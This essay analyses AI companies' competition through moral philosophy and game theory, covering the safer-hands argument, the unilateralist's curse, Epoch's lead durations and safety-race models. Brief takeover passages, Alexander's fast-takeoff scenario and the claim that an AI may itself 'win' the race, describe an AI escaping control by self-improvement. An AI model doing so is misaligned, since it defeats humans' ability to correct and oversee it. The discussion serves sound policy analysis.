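The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which the replacement would be worse. In the University of Notre Dame's extract, *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. George could therefore argue both that the research will happen without him and that it would be safer in his hands, and a utilitarian would tell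 him to take the job.

Williams doubts that this is the right answer, and he objects even more to the idea that it is obvious. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), he complains both that utilitarians make people responsible for too much, including what others do, and that people who think like utilitarians cannot keep their integrity. George would have to treat his opposition to chemical warfare as one more unpleasant feeling to weigh against his salary.

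Glover was unpersuaded. He thought that people who refuse on such grounds may be protecting their own integrity while others suffer the consequences. He retells a story from Dostoevsky in which an angel uses an onion to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. If the zealous chemist's weapons would kill thousands more people than George's would, it is hard to see why those people should die to preserve George's integrity.

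Integrity is a better reason for a person to refuse a job than for a company to stay out of a market. An engineer may refuse to work on something she thinks is terrible without proving that her refusal will save lives. But a company has no inner life to protect, and its executives are mostly deciding about risks to other people. The useful part of Williams's argument for them is that a rival's recklessness doesn't excuse their own. If a company skips a test and its model kills people, the company is responsible for skipping the test, however many tests its competitors skipped.

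George also differs from a frontier developer in that he would do good by working slowly. Glover considered a scientist who takes the weapons job intending to do just enough to avoid being sacked, and worried that a life of pretence at work would corrupt the rest of his character. A frontier company does not have this option, because it must work about as hard as its rivals to stay near the frontier. Any advantage of its taking part has to come from building more safely at much the same speed.

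### When does a careful company lower the risk?

An illustrative calculation shows what the safer-hands argument depends on. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if the careful company stays out. If it joins, it has a 50% chance of leading the field, and the risk falls to 10% if it does. If a rival leads instead, the risk rises to 25%, because the company's entry has made everyone hurry.

The total risk is half of 10% plus half of 25%, or 17.5%. That is below the original 20%, so the company has made the world safer, even though it has made its rivals more dangerous. But if its entry raises the risk under a rival's lead to 32%, the total is 5% plus 16%, or 21%, and the company should have stayed out. The break-even point is 30%, where the total is again 20%.

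More generally, let b be the risk if the company stays out, q its chance of leading if it enters, c the risk if it leads, and r the risk if a rival leads after its entry. The total risk after entry is qc + (1 − q)r. Entry lowers the risk if this is less than b, which we can rearrange as:

q(b − c) > (1 − q)(r − b)

The left side is the risk the company removes by leading, multiplied by its chance of leading. The right side is the risk it adds by speeding up its rivals, multiplied by the chance that one of them leads anyway. With b at 20% and c at 10%, the break-even point depends heavily on q:

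| Chance that the careful company leads | Break-even risk if a rival leads |
|---|---|
| 20% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% |

A company that expects to lead can therefore excuse a lot of acceleration. That makes the argument dangerous, because the obvious way to improve one's chance of leading is to go faster, which makes rivals go faster too. A careful company that will probably lose can justify very little acceleration. With a 20% chance of leading, it does more harm than good if it raises its rivals' risk by more than 2.5 percentage points.

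The result is just as sensitive to the company's own carefulness. If the risk under its lead is 15% rather than 10%, and the rivals' risk is 25%, the total is 20% and the benefit disappears. The company must also estimate realistically how careful it will be after several years of competitive pressure, rather than assume it will be as careful as its founders were when they wrote the business plan.

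A company can also make its rivals more careful. If they copy its safeguards, r may fall below b, and then the company reduces the risk even if it never leads. But the 20% baseline should include whatever the founders would have done instead. Glover made this point about the weapons scientist, who could look for more useful research. If the founders could have reduced the risk to 17% by working on safety elsewhere or campaigning for regulation, then 17.5% is a worse result.

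Nobody can measure b once the company exists, because we can't observe the world without it. Nobody can measure c or r the way an insurer measures the risk of a house fire either, because there has been no series of AI catastrophes to count. Outsiders can make a rough guess at q from models and market positions. How much one company's entry speeds up the others is perhaps the most important unknown, and one of the hardest to estimate, because the rivals had many other reasons to hurry. We can use the calculation to identify which facts would matter, but any exact answer would be a guess.

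A company that passes the test still faces the objection that it imposes risk on people without their consent. In the successful version of the example, everyone runs a 10% risk of disaster if the company leads.

### Why the most optimistic company tends to decide

When nobody can measure the risk, honest people will disagree about it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this is dangerous when any one of them can act alone. Suppose several people want only what is best for everyone, and each could release some new technology. Each estimates its value, with some error, and releases it if the estimate is positive. If the technology is harmful, it will still be released if just one of them overestimates its value enough to get a positive estimate.

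In their mathematical model, each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an agent goes ahead if its estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that the error is at most x. If the true value V is negative, an agent correctly holds back with probability F(−V). All N agents hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N. The estimates are accurate on average, but whether anyone goes ahead depends on the highest one. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

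Sensible agents could correct for this by being more cautious when they know that others face the same choice. Under slightly fuller assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* emphasises that the curse is a problem only for agents who ignore their own fallibility. This is right, but it helps only if the people deciding make the correction, and founders of technology companies have a reputation for trusting their own judgment.

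The careful AI company doesn't quite fit the model, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, and the safer-hands argument depends on that being false. But the unilateralist's curse still applies when people estimate their own carefulness. Suppose five groups of researchers are each thinking of founding a careful frontier company, and each would in fact make things slightly worse. The group most likely to go ahead is the one that most overestimates its own caution or most underestimates how much it will hurry the others. Its founders may be sincere, so their sincerity is little evidence that they are right.

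The curse also applies to slowing down. If a joint pause works only when every frontier developer takes part, the developer least in favor of it can prevent it by refusing to join.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy, a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should act alone less often. They could share their evidence, adjust their estimates or accept a group decision, such as a majority vote, even when they disagree with it. But a vote limited to those who can take the action may be biased, since it leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was wrong. A vote among frontier AI developers, for example, would leave out researchers who refused to work for one.

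*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the opposite complaint, that people who acted without permission have done the world a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history may not favour their principle. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would probably have disapproved. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The stakes also differ, because most of the mavericks we admire could have been mistaken without endangering humanity.

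### Anthropic's case for building

Anthropic's founding rationale is the best-known version of the safer-hands argument. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called it a middle way. He argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic would try to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

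Amodei stated the underlying claim more exactly in November. He wrote that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI, compared with a world in which it did not exist, if it developed good safety techniques, made responsible decisions and argued for sensible rules. This is the right comparison, and a more demanding one than whether Anthropic is safer than its competitors. He also denied that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. On his account, most of the benefit comes from other companies copying what Anthropic does. In the calculation, he is therefore relying on a lower r at least as much as on Anthropic's chance of leading.

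He conceded that the lead that gives a company the most influence "also accelerates the field." He wrote that Anthropic had tried to manage this tension for six years and had surely made many mistakes. He still thought its record justified the strategy, and said it had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

This was a significant admission by the company's founder that its strategy speeds up AI development. But Amodei didn't say by how much, and the argument depends on that. In September he said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere. So his company helped to cause some of the acceleration he now wants to slow.

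The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the bargain is bad. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and draws its competitors into both. That might be worthwhile if the practices were good enough, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also thinks Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, since nothing else would make the strategy defensible. If Mowshowitz is right, c is not far below b, so Anthropic would gain little by leading and could justify almost no acceleration.

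Mowshowitz's other argument is harder to answer. Amodei says that a company can still influence its rivals from behind, only less powerfully. Mowshowitz infers that Anthropic could run the race to the top from second place, or from a shared first. A close second still pushes the leader to move faster, so this would not remove all of the acceleration. But Anthropic has to show that the extra influence from being first is worth the extra speed, and Amodei's essay describes this tension without showing that the trade is worthwhile.

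The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, a historical example used by Bostrom and colleagues, shows why Anthropic's promise to stop if AI cannot be built safely may not be enough. In 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce a powerful explosion, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on an atomic bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, but leaving could not undo what he had started.

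### Why can every company tell this story?

Any company can make the safer-hands argument if it believes a rival is more reckless, and that belief is easy to form. Employees know about their own company's safety meetings and postponed launches, but they mostly know competitors through their products and embarrassing incidents. Two companies can therefore each sincerely believe that they are the more careful one, although at most one of them is right. Katja Grace, writing in *Time* in 2023, compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One of them knows that the ice may break if he sprints, but he reasons that Bob might go for it and that "I can sprint more carefully than Bob", though Bob could reason the same way about him.

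The argument may also be harmful when many people believe it, even if it is sound for one of them. Glover discussed a similar worry about his own view, that most people are too biased towards themselves to be trusted with subtle calculations of consequences. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, one solution is to keep such reasoning secret, so that others don't use it to excuse terrible things. Glover thought that a few secret exceptions could be consistent with morality. But an AI company can hardly keep secret its argument that the technology is safer in its hands, since it needs the argument to recruit researchers and reassure the public. Each company that succeeds with the argument also makes it easier for the next company to use it.

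Evidence could still distinguish a true claim from a self-serving one. A company's promise to stop would mean much more if the company had written down, before it knew the results, what would make it stop building or give up the lead, and if outsiders could check whether those conditions had been met. It would also help if the company committed to stopping when its rivals did, which is what separates Parfit's innocent Y from the guilty one. If a company finds a new reason to continue whatever its rivals do, it is probably not building because of them.

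Sacrifices are evidence too, if the company had a real choice and outsiders can see what it gave up. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision. A list of good deeds chosen by the company is therefore weak evidence. It would be better to look at every major release over several years, including the ones the company would rather not discuss, and count how often it chose the safer option when that meant giving up something significant.

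Independent evaluators could check whether a company is more careful than its rivals by running the same tests on all their models and examining how each company behaves when it is in a hurry. It also matters whether rivals have adopted the company's safeguards when they would not have done so otherwise.

Acceleration is the hardest part to check, and the part companies have the least reason to investigate. Rivals' internal schedules would show whether they brought launches forward or cut tests short after a careful company released a stronger model. Researchers could also check whether that company first demonstrated a capability that others then rushed to copy. A company that publishes its safety research but never tries to estimate how much it has sped up its rivals has examined only the part of the argument that favours it.

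## Is AI development a race that someone can win?

A company that hurries to beat a reckless rival assumes that AI development has a finish line and that it matters who crosses it first. Katja Grace thinks public debate loses track of the difference between what people are doing and what it is in their interest to do. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing chess as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their strategy is a mistake because they aren't in a chess tournament. Similarly, the fact that many people are building AI very fast doesn't show that going fast is the best move, even for someone completely selfish.

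The difference matters because people use the race to justify moving fast even when it greatly harms others, and giving up on persuading competitors to slow down because their incentive to win is supposedly too strong. Neither is justified if the competitors are wrong to believe that someone can win.

"Win the race" is good advice only if there is a finish line, contestants reach it by moving fast, the first to cross it keeps the advantage, and arriving first is good for the winner.

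### Where is the finish line?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses electricity as an example of a technology with no lasting winner. Thomas Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Much the same is true of cars and computers. Alexander's main exception is nuclear weapons, because a country either has them or doesn't. When the United States built the atomic bomb, its enemies had nothing like it, but when it built stealth bombers, they still had planes that were only slightly worse. He thinks AI usually resembles the bomber, since a developer two years behind still has a model, though a worse one.

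In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that the space race ended when someone planted a flag on the moon, while countries that develop military AI keep accumulating capabilities. They argue that a country could win that contest for good only by permanently disabling the loser, either by conquering it or threatening to annihilate it. Politicians who mean this when they talk about winning should say so.

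It is hard to say which company is ahead, because three rankings from November 2026 had three different leaders. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall list on Arena, a website where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. No OpenAI model made Arena's top ten, but that was just before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark covering fields such as chip design, finance and biology, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judged it bad at software engineering.

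There may still be a finish line that nobody has reached. The best candidate is recursive self-improvement, and Alexander accepts that there would be a winner of some kind if a model crossed some threshold and then improved itself without limit. He also describes a second possible finish line, the point at which AI could destroy humanity unless someone has aligned it. If AI will eventually reach that point, developers who care about alignment might want to get there before those who don't. But he adds that nobody, including those developers, yet knew how to align such an AI.

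The first condition therefore depends on whether AI development has a sudden threshold. If AI takes over a little more of the research each year, there may never be a point when anyone has won.

### How long does a lead last?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one capabilities index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

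The leader has changed since that count ended. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

These numbers make companies' leads look less secure than they are. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. It also counts a change when a company's new model beats its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company held first place for more than six months.

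Epoch AI has also measured how far open models trail closed ones. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so this lag is a rough guide to how long only a few companies have a new capability. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months earlier if the open model had to have the higher score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate for cybersecurity, and Epoch AI has compared Chinese and American models in a similar way.

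| Who trails whom | Period | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open models behind closed ones, in cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The true lag is probably longer than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers could not prepare for, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

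Leads are short partly because knowledge about AI spreads. Arbel and Tokson note that Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017, and that OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Companies can also distil a rival's model by training their own on its answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even a secretive company reveals something by releasing a product. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it described little of how the model worked, but competitors could now see that letting a model reason at length before answering improved its results. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

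Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories, capital and unwritten know-how. They think AI ideas spread more easily, through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. But frontier AI also needs enormous amounts of computing power, which is harder to copy than an idea. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022.

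The leading group has been much more stable than any one company's position in it. Every model that has topped Epoch's index since 2023 was American. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A company can therefore earn a lot of money by staying a few months ahead of the followers, but it has to keep improving because being first once doesn't give it a permanent advantage.

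### Could a small lead become decisive?

The best argument that AI is a race is that recursive self-improvement could make a small lead grow, so past leads, including the seven-week ones, are a poor guide to the lead that matters. This could end in what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world.

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them three months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, so its lead lasts but never becomes decisive. Now suppose AI speeds up its own development so much that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, with the first taking six months, the second three months, the third six weeks, and so on.

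| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 10.5 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 11.25 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 11.6 | 32 | 3.7 | 8.7 |

The follower is still only three months behind at the end, but the leader goes through several generations in those three months. The leader's capability would become infinite in month twelve, which is impossible, so something has to slow its growth before then. The argument for a decisive lead depends on growth continuing to accelerate for several doublings before the slowdown.

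Arbel and Tokson expect AI self-improvement to reach its limits early. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, and developers have generally had to multiply their computing power for each further improvement. Chips, factories and electricity would become bottlenecks even if the AI produced excellent ideas. Arbel and Tokson conclude that competitors would soon catch up once their own models started to improve themselves. Alexander is also sceptical of a sudden takeoff, because computing power often limits AI progress.

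Their point about leaks is weaker here, however. Competitors learnt from o1 because OpenAI released it. A company that uses AI to improve AI doesn't have to release anything until it has finished, and its rivals can't distil a model they can't access. They would have to rely on spies or departing employees, or have the same ideas themselves.

So far there is little evidence either way. Fable 5.2 scored higher than expected from the recent trend, as might happen if AI had begun to speed up AI research, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that its score is just one data point. The second condition has been mostly false for individual companies, but it could become true suddenly.

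### Is speed what gets you there?

Even if AI development is a race, a company can lose by moving too early or in the wrong direction. Google developed the transformer first, but OpenAI got more out of it. The second company to try something can often do it more cheaply because it knows the thing is possible. DeepSeek, for example, may have avoided many failed experiments because OpenAI had already found that long reasoning worked.

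Customers don't always want the most intelligent model. Arbel and Tokson point out that they also care about price, response time and reliability. Kan and colleagues think Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. But Interconnects says that many people, its author included, still pay for the most intelligent model even though open models keep improving. A company can profit from being first, but it can also do well by being cheaper or more reliable.

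The third condition is most plausible if the race ends at recursive self-improvement, because faster research then directly speeds up further research. Even so, a company in a hurry may neglect security. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI companies' defences are often too weak to keep out skilled government hackers, and that the pressure to race makes this worse. If a company saves a month by postponing security work and a rival then steals its weights, the rival also benefits from the faster development.

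### Would the winner be glad to have won?

Many experts worry that the prize in this race could itself be harmful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the "AGI race is a race towards the edge of a cliff", because nobody knows how to control systems more intelligent than we are (Fortune, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can. Grace had argued in *Time* that AI development differs from an arms race in this respect, because one side can at least win an arms race by getting ahead, while the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

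In her later essay, Grace describes cities that are each trying to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. It would be strange for a city to conclude that it should bring in the biggest horse just because its neighbours were pulling hard.

The image leaves out the possibility that soldiers hidden in a neighbour's horse might go on to attack every city. This favours racing, because leaving your own horse outside wouldn't protect you from them. But a second horse would still add to the danger. If each horse independently has a 20% chance of holding soldiers who would destroy everyone, bringing in two instead of one raises the risk from 20% to 36%. Whether the treasure is worth the added risk depends on how much there is, how badly off a city would be without it, and how much searching the horse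 first would reduce the danger.

Alexander argues that in a very fast takeoff, the scenario that provides the best argument for racing, the leading developer would almost certainly lose control of its AI. The developer might go to bed with an AI slightly more capable than a person and wake up to find that it had rewritten itself many times and acquired godlike powers. There would have been no chance to correct the AI at one level before it reached the next. If AI is an ordinary technology, being a few months behind matters little. He accuses many people of inconsistency, because they dismiss alignment on the grounds that AI is an ordinary technology and then refuse to slow down for it on the grounds that there is a race to win.

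This argument works well if takeoff happens overnight, unless someone has solved alignment beforehand. Alexander says that if somebody had, we would want them to win, though it would be better still if everyone adopted their solution. But he doesn't discuss takeoffs of intermediate speed. In the arithmetic above, the leader's advantage grew from 1.4 times to nearly nine times in a little under six months. That advantage might be decisive, and the leader would have some time for testing, at least in the early months.

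Someone who favours racing can therefore say that a careful developer should get ahead and then use its lead to make its AI safe. But if the developer pauses to do this, its rival catches up, and if it keeps improving the AI instead, it gains its decisive advantage with a model it hasn't tested properly. It could use AI models to speed up the safety research, but then it would be relying on models whose trustworthiness it still needs to establish. Any risks it took to get ahead also reduce the safety it gains from its lead.

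Alexander's reply doesn't refute the whole case for being ahead, but the remaining case is for getting a lead and being willing to give it up, which is different from trying to win. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to recursive self-improvement. Someone who believed that a decisive advantage was available would want to speed up at that point.

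### How much is first place worth?

Arbel and Tokson, who write mainly about the United States, think an American lead in AI is worth having in the way that a lead in any other important industry is. But they object that race talk treats "these marginal benefits as categorical imperatives", Immanuel Kant's term for commands that hold unconditionally. Governments weigh the benefits of a strong industry against its dangers when they regulate drugs, cars or coal-fired power stations, and Arbel and Tokson see no reason to treat AI differently.

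The same reasoning applies to a company. Suppose a further safety test takes four weeks, and a new model will probably lead for about seven. By waiting, the company gives up some sales, some publicity and perhaps a few recruits. Managers can weigh these losses against the chance that the test will find something serious. If they say that they have to win, they have decided not to wait before making that comparison.

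If a four-week lead has even a small chance of bringing control of the future, its benefit isn't marginal, and one could argue that it is worth more than any amount of testing. But that chance has to be weighed against the danger, and a model that might be about to improve itself beyond anyone's reach is also the one its developer has most reason to test.

### What does calling it a race do?

Calling AI development a race can affect how people behave even where the word describes their situation badly. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, argues that assuming there is a race leaves little room to question the race itself, or to ask whether winning it in a particular way would be good for everyone. Governments may also come to see ethical rules merely as a way to get ahead, and then drop them when gaining an advantage seems urgent enough.

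The institute found a small example in the indexes that rank countries by their readiness for AI. Some governments have made rising in these rankings official policy. Yet one index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, gave the existence of a national AI strategy the same weight as the share of people who use the internet. A government could move up by publishing a strategy document, even if its citizens were no better off.

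Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that talk of a race can start one. Each country sees the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response, which seems to confirm the other's fears. Arbel and Tokson also think the race gives companies an excuse to neglect safety.

It is hard to tell how much of the hurry in AI development comes from calling it a race. Companies that depend on sales and investors would compete fiercely whatever anyone called it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Pachocki as saying that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes in the stakes, but giving up the metaphor would not have changed the fact that his company had competitors.

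The framing probably matters more when people are deciding on rules. Tech.co's *ChatGPT Owner on AI* reported that an earlier OpenAI blueprint for American policy called AI a race that America "can and must win". If legislators accept that description, anyone who proposes a delay has to explain why America should risk losing, whereas if they think of AI as a dangerous and profitable industry, the company has to justify going ahead without one.

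### The case for competition

Someone can reject the idea that AI development is a race to be won and still want AI companies to compete. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In it, they write that they want many companies to succeed, "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". They argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power.

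Competition benefits customers. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper new model, performed about as well on its index as the older GPT-6 Astra for roughly 15% of the cost per task. Much of the saving comes from better engineering, but a company without competitors would have had less reason to pass it on. Customers who dislike one company's restrictions, or think its model is biased, can also switch to another.

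The argument about power is more important. Altman wrote in September that it could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else, and that no single laboratory or country should gain outsized power, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Alexander is less worried because he thinks an aligned superintelligence would create so much wealth that there would be little left to fight over, and that most leaders would let everyone enjoy it as long as they weren't actual sadists. He admits that his argument depends heavily on this last condition. The argument also seems to miss what most people fear about absolute power. Even people who have everything they could want have a serious complaint if they keep it only as long as a ruler they can't remove allows it.

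But competition doesn't reliably prevent this outcome. Five strong companies keep power divided only until one gets a decisive lead, and competing hard may help one get it. Customers also reward what they can see, such as price and quality, while most of the danger of a catastrophe falls on other people. Altman and Brockman seem to recognise this, since they also call for shared safety standards so that more cautious companies don't lose out.

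OpenAI has a reason to hold these views, because less than two weeks earlier its best model had come second to Anthropic's, and a company in second place naturally prefers a world without a sole winner. Altman and Brockman also don't explain what OpenAI would do if it pulled far ahead. Their proposal to limit how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become is more substantial than their remark about winners. If every developer had to stop at the same level, and outsiders could check that they did, no company could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

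The benefits of competition come from customers having several capable companies to choose between, and don't require those companies to go as fast as they can. Airlines, for example, compete on price and comfort while following the same safety rules. The benefits would end if one AI company won outright, so a company that values them has a reason not to try to win outright.

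## When does competition make it pay to cut safety?

Where AI companies have no shared safety rules like those of airlines, whether a company would benefit from cutting its safety effort depends on what its rivals choose. Game theorists' models of this problem are far simpler than the industry, and their percentages are not forecasts. But the models help to identify which facts or beliefs would have to change before restraint became the better choice for a company.

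### Same rules, different games

Suppose two companies each choose whether to be careful or to race for a prize worth 10. They split the prize equally if they make the same choice, but a lone racer takes all of it. The risk of disaster is zero if neither races, d1 if one does, and d2 if both do. In a disaster, neither company gets the prize and each loses a further 10, even if it was careful.

Two careful companies get 5 each. A lone racer expects 10(1 − d1) − 10d1, or 10 − 20d1, while its careful rival expects −10d1. Two racers each expect 5(1 − d2) − 10d2, or 5 − 15d2. Here is what a company can expect under three pairs of risks:

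| Risk with one racer, and with two | The company's choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20% | Be careful | 5 | −1 |
| | Race | 8 | 2 |
| 30%, 40% | Be careful | 5 | −3 |
| | Race | 4 | −1 |
| 30%, 60% | Be careful | 5 | −3 |
| | Race | 4 | −4 |

With risks of 10% and 20%, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and expect 2 each, although they could have had 5 each if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is usually what people mean when they say that competition forces companies to cut corners. Promises to be careful do little to help here, because each company would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

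With risks of 30% and 40%, a lone racer expects only 4, so a company that trusts its rival to be careful has no reason to race. But if it expects the rival to race, it does better to race too, because it then expects to lose 1 rather than 3. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both companies being careful or both racing, and which one they reach depends on trust. Being careful is the better choice if the chance that the rival will be careful is at least two in three. Good evidence about the rival can therefore change what a company does, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

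If the risk of disaster is 30% when one company races and 60% when both do, a company should be careful whatever its rival does. Joining a rival that is already racing would get it a half share of the prize if all goes well, but would also double the risk of a disaster that would hit it too. Two companies that believed these numbers would not need an agreement to hold back.

More generally, racing against a careful rival pays if d1 is below 25%. Racing against another racer pays if the company's half of the prize, multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it, is worth more than the added danger:

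5(1 − d2) > 10(d2 − d1)

A fourth possible game is chicken, in which each company wants to race only if the other doesn't. This happens if the risk is 10% with one racer and 50% with two.

The prize and the loss from disaster were the same throughout, so a company's beliefs about risk determine which game it thinks it is playing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, includes interactive games in which readers can enter their own probability of doom. Models of competition between countries have a similar structure. In one by the research organisation RAND, countries decide whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of arriving first against the perceived risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

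Rivals may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one company believes the risks are 10% and 20%, and the other believes they are 30% and 40%. The more optimistic company will race whatever the other does. If the pessimistic company knows this, it will race too, even though it expects to end up worse off. One optimistic company can therefore start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid, even if it bears no ill will.

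The incentive to race also depends on how much of the damage a company counts as its own. Suppose each company loses 2 in a disaster rather than 10, perhaps because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. All three pairs of risks then produce a prisoner's dilemma. Even at 30% and 60%, a lone racer expects 6.4, more than the 5 it would expect if neither company raced, and a company facing a racer expects 0.8 if it races and −0.6 if it doesn't. People who think AI companies will be careful because a catastrophe would ruin them too are assuming that the companies' losses would be large compared with the prize.

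### How careful can the leader afford to be?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models an AI race in which each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, c, and the team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

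Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a company, e can measure how much it thinks it would lose by coming second, even if it doesn't dislike its rivals.

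Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can still win, but only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, which is also the second team's expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the second team gets 1 − e when it does. Overtaking therefore pays if

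s − D > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible, since a disaster would harm it too. But if its safety is above D/e, the second team will choose a lower level of safety and win. So the leader chooses D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues state this result without showing the algebra.

With a lead of 0.2, it gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
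|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

When e is 0.4, the limit is 0.5 because the second team would gain by overtaking a leader with a higher safety level. If the leader chose 0.6, for example, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4, but it would expect only 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, by staying behind. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team would have to go below 0.3 to win, and it would expect exactly 0.3 by staying behind, so it would not overtake.

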